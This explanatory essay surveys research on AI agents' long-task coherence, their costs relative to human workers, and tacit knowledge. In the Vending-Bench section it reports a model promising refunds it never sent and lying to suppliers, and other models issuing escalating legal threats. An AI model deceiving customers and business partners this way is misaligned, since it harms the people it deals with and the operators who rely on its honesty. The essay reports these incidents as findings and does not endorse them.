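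Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench to measure how well they stay coherent over long runs. As Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson described it in 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It has to find suppliers, email orders, restock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. No single decision is hard, but a run can last for more than 20 million tokens. In the original version, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 or so tokens, though it could save other information in a notepad and a searchable database.

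The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried it for five hours finished with $844. But in its worst run the model ended with $476, less than it started with. Failures usually began with a small mistake. In one run, the agent assumed an order had arrived before it had. When it couldn't restock the machine, it decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Another model responded to a supposedly missing delivery with increasingly extravagant legal threats.

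Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down when their context windows filled up and found little connection, so a bigger window alone would not have fixed the problem. The agents wrote a false claim into their own record and acted on it for days, much like the models that did worse after reading their own errors.

Newer models rarely break down like this. Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average of $5,478. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, though some of its methods would be a liability in a real business, since it promised customers refunds that it didn't send and lied to suppliers. More recent models have probably done better. Andon Labs calculates that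 a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, but no person has played through the simulation to test this. Staying coherent for the whole year is now a solved problem, but both models ran the business far less profitably than the estimate suggests is possible.

### Games without instructions

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and Vending-Bench at least gives the agent the goal of making money. People can also work out what to do in a situation nobody has explained to them. ARC-AGI-3, a test the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures this ability with original games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few buttons. No text explains what the buttons do, what the shapes mean or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on rules the player has to discover in earlier ones.

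ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public, who had never seen them and received no instructions. It kept only games that more than one tester could finish. So the human score of 100% means that some people can complete each game, and a typical person might well get stuck on a few.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. At launch, ARC Prize compared each model with the second-best of the people who had played the game for the first time:

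score for a level = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. Models that try every button until something works therefore score poorly. But thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so the score doesn't measure how much computation a model used.

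In March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human player would get about this score. So would one that matched the human player exactly on 63% of the total and failed the rest.

GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the games. ARC Prize uses this harness for every company's models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models.

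By late November, the gap had narrowed slightly. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for two later OpenAI models:

| Model | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's context management | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100.0% | $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |

Each model has the same parameters in both columns, so the difference comes from the harness. With better handling of its own history, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about a sixth as much to run and wasted far fewer moves. A low score on the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a network can't learn an unknown game, since the same network can do it perfectly when its memory is arranged differently. The cost of a task also depends on the whole agent, and measuring only the standard version would have overestimated it about sixfold.

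The claim that neural networks can match human performance at comparable cost requires only that the network and its memory software together do the task cheaply. If OpenAI's engineers had written rules for these particular games, there would be a strong objection that the second score was as much theirs as the model's. But they supplied general-purpose memory, and the human players could use their own memories too. Comparisons between companies do become unfair if only some of them supply such features.

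A better reason for caution is that the games were no longer so unfamiliar by September. ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring private, but it published others as examples, and a developer could train a model on thousands of imitations. Practising similar games makes new ones easier for a model, although the human testers had presumably played other video games too. The results show that networks can work out the rules of a small, self-contained world about as efficiently as a person. An office has fewer clear signals of success, and Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

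### The evidence from real research

The strongest evidence against taking long horizons at face value comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate agents' 80% horizon, the length of real research task at which they succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure has already been adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

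The two sets of hours measure slightly different things. METR's come from people who were new to the task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers based their time estimates on themselves, familiarity could account for a factor of ten, leaving gaps of roughly three and four. Messier goals and stricter judges could explain much of the rest. These differences don't answer Naam's criticism of the forecasts, because an agent would have to take over the real work.

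Progress at 50% success looks faster. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's two figures for March gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes, and one fitted to the October figures gives a little over two hours. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's recent trend, though a curve fitted to two points is very rough. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the real progress was greater than these figures suggest.

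The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In October, doubling the length of a task reduced success only from 46% to 35%. This is evidence against the idea that length is the main barrier, and a reason to look for what makes some kinds of work so much harder for agents than others.

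Agents also have trouble with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The company Every, which tests new models on its own work, found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when asked to build a whole piece of software.

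## The money cost of digital work done by agents and by people

An agent that performs worse than an employee may still be worth using if it is cheap enough, and one that performs at least as well may cost too much to run. A useful comparison therefore needs the scores that agents and people reach at each level of spending. The cost of a person is mostly wages, while the cost of an agent is mostly token charges, plus the cost of any experiments it runs.

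Suppose a company wants to make a program run faster. A programmer charges $100 an hour and speeds it up by 1% an hour. An agent makes quick progress at first and then slows down. After spending x dollars, they have achieved speed-ups, in per cent, of

person: x / 100

agent: √x / 5.

| Money spent | Agent's speed-up | Person's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1% | 0.25% |
| $100 | 2% | 1% |
| $400 | 4% | 4% |
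| $900 | 6% | 9% |

One way to summarise these curves is to compare costs at a fixed score. The agent is cheaper than the programmer for a 2% speed-up ($100 versus $200) but more expensive for a 6% speed-up ($900 versus $600).

The curves show averages, and individual runs vary. If the company needs at least 2%, it can work out the cost per success:

cost per success = cost of an attempt / chance of success.

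If half of the agent's $100 runs reach 2%, each success costs $100 / 0.5 = $200 on average. The programmer also costs $200 per success, assuming the programmer always reaches 2%.

In this example, the expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and the person do equally well, is $400. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR has also listed related measures, including the most money that an agent can save. Here that is $100, which the company saves by spending $100 on the agent and then switching to the programmer.

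The cost per success can be misleading, because the formula assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success and that somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. GPT-5, for example, failed some of METR's tasks every time, so more retries on those would probably have wasted money. The expenditure horizon is undefined when an agent beats people at every budget, because the curves never cross.

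An agent can beat a person on a $100 budget and lose on a $900 budget, even though the company could spend the $900 on nine $100 runs. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found most of these, another run mostly finds the same ones again, while a person can look for other kinds.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord pointed out that agents' time horizons could be growing partly because developers were spending more and more on each task. He compared this to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible rather than what is practical.

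To check, Ord estimated agents' hourly cost from a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5. The chart shows the time horizon each agent reaches at each level of spending. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

People cost about $120 an hour at every task length. The agents' hourly cost was lowest on fairly short tasks and rose sharply near their limits. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. The hourly cost of xAI's Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task.

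Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

He also listed several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and he didn't plot cost against release date. Some agents held back their answers until the last moment, which distorts their curves. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked much more expensive than their competitors. He suspected that their true costs were several times lower, because METR had based its estimates on the prices of the older o1.

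A more serious problem is that the chart's spending figure is a limit for each task, not the amount an agent typically spends. Raising the limit lets an agent finish a few tasks that take people four hours or more, which raises its fitted horizon. Ord's method then divides a budget big enough for those long tasks by a horizon of only two hours.

METR's published runs suggest much lower costs for typical tasks. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task of one to two hours, it used a median of $1.29 worth of tokens, or roughly 1% of what a person would charge. For recent leading models on tasks near their horizons, the share is around 3%, and it hasn't risen from one model to the next. These figures somewhat understate the agents' costs, since they leave out failures and agents tend to succeed where the work is cheap. But including the failures makes a big difference only for a few models, such as o1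 and o3.

Ord is probably right that getting the last bit of performance from any model is expensive, but his hourly figures look far too high for ordinary use. Even his highest figure, $350 an hour for o3 at a 50% success rate, works out to $700 for each hour of successful work. That is about six times the human rate, which is within the factor of ten that the assumption allows.

Failures add more to the cost of harder tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents, reports that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks solved gives $838 per success, more than eight times the cost of the successful runs alone. These figures imply that it solved about 47% of the tasks. For every model in the test, at least 83% of the money went on tasks the model never solved, so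 recognising hopeless runs early would save a lot of money.

Hunyuan hy4 had the lowest cost per solved task, at $19. Its average cost per attempted task was $3.71, which implies that it solved about one in five. GPT-6 Astra cost 44 times as much per solved task, but this ratio doesn't measure their relative efficiency, because the two averages cover different sets of solved tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's set presumably includes many that hy4 couldn't have solved at any price.

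### Speeding up NanoGPT

In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR measured whole expenditure curves on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Experts had already worked on the problem for two years, setting 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026 and cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

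To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled up those estimates because they were well below the contributors' figures. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost had stayed surprisingly steady even as the easy ideas ran out.

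METR then gave six models the code from record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips for experiments and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran the agents' solutions many times to see which gains were real.

The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000.

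The agents' ideas varied in quality. GPT-5.5 found from its logs that data loading was slow and rewrote that part of the program. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the agents' contributions. But he described most of their changes as fiddling with settings, and would have rejected some as brittle, such as one that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy. The changes he would have accepted accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

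The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it may have underestimated the human cost. One contributor with 18 records spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. Counting that time would add about 28 hours per record, which would roughly double the human cost and make the agents look better by comparison. METR also left out what people spent on chips, although the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on all their records.

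The agents could have been cheaper too. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup was wasteful. But it doubts that a better setup would have led to much bigger speed-ups. Whether agents can reach bigger speed-ups matters more for the assumption than their price does. Opus 4.8 reached about 1.3% for the same money as a person, well within a factor of ten, but its curve had nearly flattened by then. If it could never reach 5%, no amount of money would be enough, while a person would need about $12,500.

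However, the result covers only one problem, and the models tested are no longer the best. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra came later still. The biggest change between the models METR tested was in how much progress they could make. Spending $10,000 on GPT-5 produced no progress, while Opus 4.8, released within a year of it, produced about as much as one or two human contributions.

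METR's study also left out people and agents working together. A person who used an agent for the quick gains and then took over might do better than either alone, though METR notes that in an earlier experiment, people with AI help did worse than people without it.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Most paid work has no clear score like NanoGPT's, so GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, relies on expert judgement. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and produced a document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which.

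In the original study, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 48% of the time. The figure for GPT-5 was 39%. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed the test and sells GPT-5.4.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average professional's cost at $361 per task and GPT-5's at less than a dollar. But somebody has to check whether the model's work is good enough, which took an expert almost two hours and cost $86. If the expert does the task from scratch whenever the model fails, the average cost is

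model + review + chance of failure × person = $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307.

GPT-5 therefore saves only about 15%, even though its own work costs several hundred times less than a person's. Raising the success rate to GPT-5.4's 83% would reduce the cost to about $148. Even with a perfect model, the cost would be $87 if an expert still checked everything, so the company would save at most about three quarters of the original cost. The expert could instead ask the model to try again until it succeeds. For GPT-5, this would cost about $87 / 0.39 = $223 per success if each attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding.

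This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad answer. Experts classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning that the answer could have done serious harm if used, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. If the reviewer missed one such mistake, it could easily cost more than the model had saved on hundreds of tasks. But an employer would normally check a junior employee's work too, and the $361 doesn't include the cost of that check.

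GDPval also leaves out parts of the job, such as finding out what the client wants, which can take longer than writing the document. Each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the model gets no chance to ask questions or revise its work.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on larger pieces of work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published it in October 2025. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated adverts, architectural plans and small video games. The projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of about $630, though half cost $200 or less. Evaluators compared each agent's result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's result.

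The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By early 2026, the best score had risen only to about 4%. Common problems included unfinished work, files that wouldn't open and results that looked amateurish. Those agents are now well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about models such as GPT-6 Astra, but the same agents were doing well on GDPval at the time.

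When the success rate is this low, checking the work adds a lot to the cost of each success. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and a client spends $20 worth of time inspecting it. At a 4% success rate, each success costs ($10 + $20) / 0.04 = $750, which is more than the freelancers' average price. The agents also tended to succeed at smaller jobs. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $144,000, or 1.2%.

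The results of the two tests probably differ more because of the kind of work than because of its price. Most GDPval tasks end in text, tables or slides, which language models produce easily. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to judge how something looks, sounds or moves, and to use software that professionals operate by hand. At $750 per success, the agents would pass the factor-of-ten test on the few projects they can do, but the assumption fails on the other 96% because they produce no acceptable result.

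### Falling prices and expensive frontiers

Agents that are too expensive when they first appear may become affordable later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

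Luke Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, found that prices fell even faster on five tests of mathematics, science and games, by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way of reaching each score at each date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of o3, which cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

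This fall in price hardly matters for the assumption. A scientist who spent half an hour on each question at $100 an hour would cost $50 per question, so even the older model cost less than a hundredth as much as a person. Falling prices matter much only when an agent can do the work but costs more than ten times as much as a person.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as matching earlier bests becomes cheap. One reason is that harder tasks often take more steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees with him that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, unlocks new tasks largely by helping models make good use of longer outputs. Longer outputs can cost more in total even when each token is cheaper.

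Scarcity is another reason, because a company that is alone in offering a new ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, an opinion column about the Epoch AI report, says the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66% per quarter at first (about 75-fold a year), but by only 32% per quarter after two years (about 5-fold a year). These figures fit the scarcity explanation.

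Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using a different measure, the change in prices across the market for a constant level of ability. He estimated this from 21,024 list prices and the results of 64 tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The price of any particular model hardly changed. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and half of the fall came in two months. The estimated price didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

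Price per token can also mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use. A model that costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more for the same task. The August version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew it in November because his data couldn't establish it. One of his estimates was a rise of about 36% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. Another was a fall of about 38% a year, with an interval that also included zero. The main problem was that he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months.

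The studies therefore disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI track the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu's main index also covers expensive models. Among the cheapest models that met a minimum level of ability, Zhu found that the price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the minimum. That is still much slower than a fivefold fall, but it covers a different period and doesn't count savings from using fewer tokens. Zhu says he can't test Epoch AI's result because his per-task price data include only 14 of the 87 models that set its record-low costs.

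The cheapest route is the more relevant measure for the assumption, which requires only that some network do the task at comparable cost. But inflated test scores can distort this measure more. If questions leak into the training data, a small, cheap model can match a large one's score without matching its ability, and the price of that ability seems to fall sharply. Zhu found signs consistent with such leaks in six of the nine main tests he could check. When he removed them, his estimate of the yearly fall in price shrank from about 40% to 29%.

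An agent that can do a job but costs 30 times as much as a person will pass the factor-of-ten test in about eight months if prices fall fivefold a year, but will take more than two years if they fall by 40% a year.

### Prices and resources

A low price doesn't necessarily mean that an agent uses few resources. Zhu warns that some companies price their models strategically or sell them at a loss, so prices may differ greatly from costs. He also had only list prices to work with, while large customers negotiate unpublished discounts. He found one model being sold at three different prices at the same time.

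Prices can also overstate resource use. At 0.4 joules per token, the chips use about a cent's worth of electricity to write a million tokens. If a provider charges a dollar for those tokens, most of the price covers chips, buildings, staff and research, and some may reflect a temporary lack of competition. If a rival then offers the same model for half the price, the user pays half as much for the same number of operations.

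Wages have the same problem. An agent that costs $150 an hour passes the factor-of-ten test against Ord's $120-an-hour engineer but fails it against an equally good engineer who earns $10 an hour in another country, even though both engineers' brains use about 20 watts.

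## Tacit knowledge

OpenAI's agents did well at some kinds of research work and badly at others, and task length explained little of the difference. Some of the harder work may depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that people have but can't fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, and should turn more sharply the more the bicycle leans and more gently the faster it goes. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

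Polanyi used the term for skills, such as cycling, that nobody has managed to put into words. People also use it for local knowledge, meaning facts about one workplace, machine or customer that somebody could write down but never has. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published descriptions alone. Part of what they lacked was simple information, such as how short a certain wire had to be. A third use is for judgement about what is worth doing, such as which experiment to run next, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

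### Why it defeated hand-written programs

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain which work computers had taken over. He argued that a programmer has to state every step of a task before a computer can do it. Computers therefore took over bookkeeping and other work that follows explicit rules. People kept the work they do without being able to say how, from cleaning a hotel room to writing a persuasive argument.

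Autor saw machine learning as a possible way round the problem, but he had doubts. A network can learn from labelled pictures what chairs usually look like, but something is a chair because it's for sitting on, which pictures don't show directly. By 2024 his view had shifted, and he described AI's strengths as the reverse of those of earlier computers, because it can pick up tacit knowledge but is unreliable at following exact procedures.

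Autor's original argument shows that nobody can write certain programs by hand, but those programs could still exist. A cyclist's brain stores the skill of riding whether or not the cyclist can describe it. The argument therefore doesn't affect the claims that a suitable network exists and can run at comparable cost, though it remains an open question whether training can produce that network.

### Fitting examples without stating rules

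Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that neural networks can acquire tacit knowledge from examples, and that brains learn in much the same way. They call this process direct fitting. A network with a huge number of parameters adjusts them on one example after another until its outputs match the examples. It never has to represent the rule that produced them.

A small network trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x-values between −5 and 5, accurately predicted new points in that range but failed outside it, because it hadn't learned the formula. A second curve followed a sine wave only in the middle and wandered at random further out. After training on 30,000 points from this curve, spread from −15 to 15, the network predicted new points over the whole range. Someone who had worked out the sine formula from the middle would have got the rest wrong.

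Direct fitting therefore works when new cases fall among familiar ones. Hasson and colleagues give five conditions: the world has a stable structure, the examples cover it densely and widely, the network has enough parameters, training rewards the right thing, and a constraint keeps the network from fitting noise. Engineers can usually arrange the last three, but they can't always get the examples. Google's FaceNet learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people and reached 95–99% accuracy on standard tests, even with people it had never seen. Hasson and colleagues expect that the same network trained only on Western faces would do badly with East Asian ones, as many people do.

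A learner can apparently get dense enough examples by moving around a single object. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* compares chicks raised in chambers containing one object with networks trained on simulated views of the same chambers. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did.

The idea of falling "among" familiar cases is hard to make precise, though. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies between old ones in the strict geometric sense. They found the same for the features that trained networks had learned. So "among" has to mean something looser, such as being similar to old examples in the ways that matter for the task. Dense coverage is still a useful guide to where training will succeed,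 but nobody can use it as a test beforehand, because it's often unclear which similarities will matter.

A company may see too few cases to cover every combination of facts that matters. Suppose the right way to handle a complaint depends on six facts about the customer, each with five possibilities. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and a company with 200 complaints a year would need at least 78 years to see each one once. A language model and a new employee both start with some knowledge of how complaints work elsewhere, but that knowledge doesn't cover whatever is peculiar to this company.

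Networks should therefore be weakest where performance leaves no record to train on:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken skill | Recognising a face | Millions of examples |
| Local knowledge | Knowing which customer always pays late but does pay | A few emails, or nothing |
| Judgement | Choosing the next experiment | The choice made, but rarely the result of the alternatives |

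Practice can replace a record if something can score each attempt quickly. Without a record or a score, training has little to work with.

### Skills that leave a record

The board game Go is a good test of tacit knowledge, because strong players often can't explain why a move feels right. In 2016, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. A year later, their AlphaGo Zero learned only from the results of games against itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

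Networks can even learn skills that no person has. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained one on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors had known of no way to do so. Labels recording each patient's sex were enough for the network to learn this.

Records of laboratory know-how are patchier. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, specialists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. This suggests that models have absorbed a lot of practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks. But a written test can measure only the knowledge that experts can put into words when asked.

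*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people in a physical laboratory. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use leading language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

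Only four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%), so the comparison is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, perhaps because the missing skill may be easier to show than to describe.

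The trial tested whether models could pass laboratory knowledge on to novices, so it doesn't show that the models lack that knowledge. A world-class cyclist would also struggle to teach cycling by text message. No group in the trial exchanged messages with a human specialist, so it can't show whether a specialist would have taught the novices better. If novices did equally badly with a specialist's written advice, the problem would be the medium or the novices' manual skill. The models also date from mid-2025, so newer ones may give better advice.

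### Knowledge that stays inside an organisation

The clearest evidence on local knowledge comes from software projects. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Allowing them to use AI tools made them 19% slower. Some of them said the tools didn't know things about the project that its regular developers took for granted, which METR listed as one of several possible causes of the slowdown. Those tools are now well out of date. METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed to a speed-up, but the result was unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

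According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff can give its model Claude an underspecified engineering problem, supplying only the goal, and Claude can work out how to solve it. That is encouraging, because filling the gaps in a vague request usually takes some knowledge of the organisation it came from. But Anthropic is describing its own product. Software firms also write down far more than most employers, since their code, error logs and discussions are all stored as text. An agent would have much less to read on a hospital ward or a building site.

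Nobody seems to have published a test that isolates unwritten local knowledge. A good test would compare an agent, a new employee and someone who had worked there for years on the same tasks in the same organisation, then repeat the comparison six months later. The initial gap between the two employees would measure how much local knowledge improves performance. It could be large, since Naam notes that people who know the work may be up to ten times faster than those who don't. The second round would show whether the agent had learned as much as the new employee.

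An agent could also ask its colleagues, because people can usually state local knowledge when someone raises the subject, but it has to know what to ask. A new employee who overhears conversations or sees a manager wince at a customer's name learns that there is something to ask about. Recording meetings and calls would give agents some of these clues, so a lack of records isn't necessarily permanent, though employees might reasonably object to being recorded.

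### Predicting which research is worth doing

The best-studied cases of judgement come from research, where even experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussing the proposals in pairs.

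For their final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60% when it could reason at length. The other models' scores ranged from 41% to levels that could easily have been due to chance. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap therefore came from this misplaced weight, which may be easier to fix than poor judgment of a proposal's quality.

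Models do much better when their training includes a record of the judgement in question. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models and people predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on standard benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. A model trained on thousands of earlier comparisons got 64% of a hard set of 45 pairs right, while groups of five experts got 49%. The difference is only seven pairs, so it may be partly luck. The trained model also picked the better of two unpublished ideas 63.6% of the time, so it can't have been remembering results.

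Public benchmark results provide an unusually good record of this kind of judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collects 11,488 such pairs from 724 leaderboards. Deciding which question deserves a benchmark is harder to learn from examples. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as the record instead, and reports that ideas from a model trained this way were judged to have more potential than other models' ideas. But citations also reflect fame and fashion, and ideas that researchers abandoned have none. Researchers can also create the missing record by rating ideas themselves, and *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate model on each researcher's ratings.

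### Choosing and pursuing a question

Proposing good research seems harder for models than choosing between proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. One measure was the overlap between two reference lists. If a paper and a proposal each cite 30 works and share ten, the overlap is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The human papers overlapped with one another by roughly that much. The agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

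Agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Zhong and colleagues also had experts review proposals without knowing who had written them, since departing from human approaches could be a sign of originality. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because people who published in August 2026 had seen months of work that the agents hadn't, and most of the models were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

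*rTaste* (2026) tests how well agents choose among experiments they have proposed after reading a recent paper. Agents picked the most valuable experiment more often than expected by chance, but there was no evidence that an agent's favourite was better than the one it wrote down first. Language models decided which experiments were valuable, so this result also depends on their judgement.

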